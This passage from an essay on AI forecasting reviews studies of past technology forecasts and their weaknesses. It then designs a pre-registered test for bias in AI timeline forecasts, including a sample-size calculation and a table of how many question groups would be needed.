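Richard Albright had found the same pattern in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), which examined 100 innovations that two futurists had forecast in 1967 for the year 2000. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), he asked eight experts from various scientific fields to judge them. More than half of the innovations hadn't happened by then. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with at most half in every other field.

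The gap between text and robots in the 2016 survey is more credible than the other splits because a reader of Albright could have predicted before the survey that physical tasks would fall further behind their forecasts than information tasks. But the older collections show only that forecasts about information technology failed less often. That doesn't mean those forecasts were too cautious, so the collections give no reason to move the dates for text and code earlier.

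Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they didn't count technologies that nobody had forecast, and they consider such misses as serious as false alarms. The AI records have the same gap. A development that nobody thought to ask about can't appear in the table as an underprediction, even though failing to imagine it may be the worst underprediction of all. This would bias the table towards overprediction by an amount we can't estimate.

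Muehlhauser doubts that we can learn much from any of these collections, partly because of their vague wording and missing probabilities. One 1964 forecast was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count. He also finds the random-guess comparisons used by Fye and colleagues and by Mullins unconvincing, and without a usable baseline it is difficult to tell how hard the original forecasts were to get right.

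The choice of documents also matters a great deal. Kott and Perconti report that only 14% of the forecasts of 11 years or more succeeded in the 2013 study. In Mullins's collection, the figure was about 35% under the same rule. If success rates can differ by a factor of 2.5 between two collections from the same research group, a difference between AI and other technologies would need to be very large to be meaningful.

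### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test has to fix its questions before anyone knows the answers. Muehlhauser's ideal is a series of experiments that try different forecasting methods on a large number of varied questions and then wait for the outcomes. To measure bias in AI forecasts, such a test would need several further features:

- The questions should cover benchmarks at every stage of their life, physical tasks, computing power, revenue and public attention, in proportions that the organisers set in advance.
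- Forecasters should give full distributions, so that overconfidence doesn't look like a shift.
- Scoring should wait until every question in a round has reached its date, and the organisers should publish all the results.
- The judges should not know the forecasts.
- The organisers should group questions by likely cause before the outcomes are known. For example, everything that depends mainly on better language models would go into one group, and everything that depends on chip prices into another.

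Some causes will only become visible later. In 2016, few people would have grouped Python code with history essays on the grounds that a single chatbot might do both. The organisers could therefore ask someone who hasn't seen the forecasts to revise the groups after the outcomes are known.

How many groups would the test need? Suppose each group has *m* questions whose percentile positions correlate at *ρ*, and that different groups are independent. To detect a shift of *δ* in the average position 80% of the time, at the usual 5% threshold, we need roughly

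groups = (2.8² / 12*δ*²) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) / *m*

The 2.8 is 1.96 + 0.84, as in the formula for the sign test, and the 12 comes from the variance of a uniform distribution. The table assumes lognormal waiting times with a sigma of 1, and a correlation of 0.5 within groups:

| Forecast waits are too long by a factor of | Average position | Groups needed with one question each | Groups needed with five questions each |
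|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.55 | 250 | 150 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 51 | 31 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 19 | 11 |

The same numbers apply if forecast waits are too short by these factors. Adding questions to each group helps little. With 20 questions per group instead of five, the number of groups needed to detect a factor of 1.5 falls only from 31 to 27, while the total number of questions rises from 155 to 540.

Thirty-one groups may be hard to find, and they would not be fully independent, because an investment boom can speed up language models, robots and chips together. If the average correlation between groups in the same period is just 0.05, 30 groups provide about as much information as 12 independent ones, and adding more groups can never raise that figure above 20. To detect a factor of 1.5, the organisers would have to repeat the test in three separate periods, with 450 questions in total. This would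 take three years with one-year forecasts, or thirty years with ten-year forecasts and periods that don't overlap.
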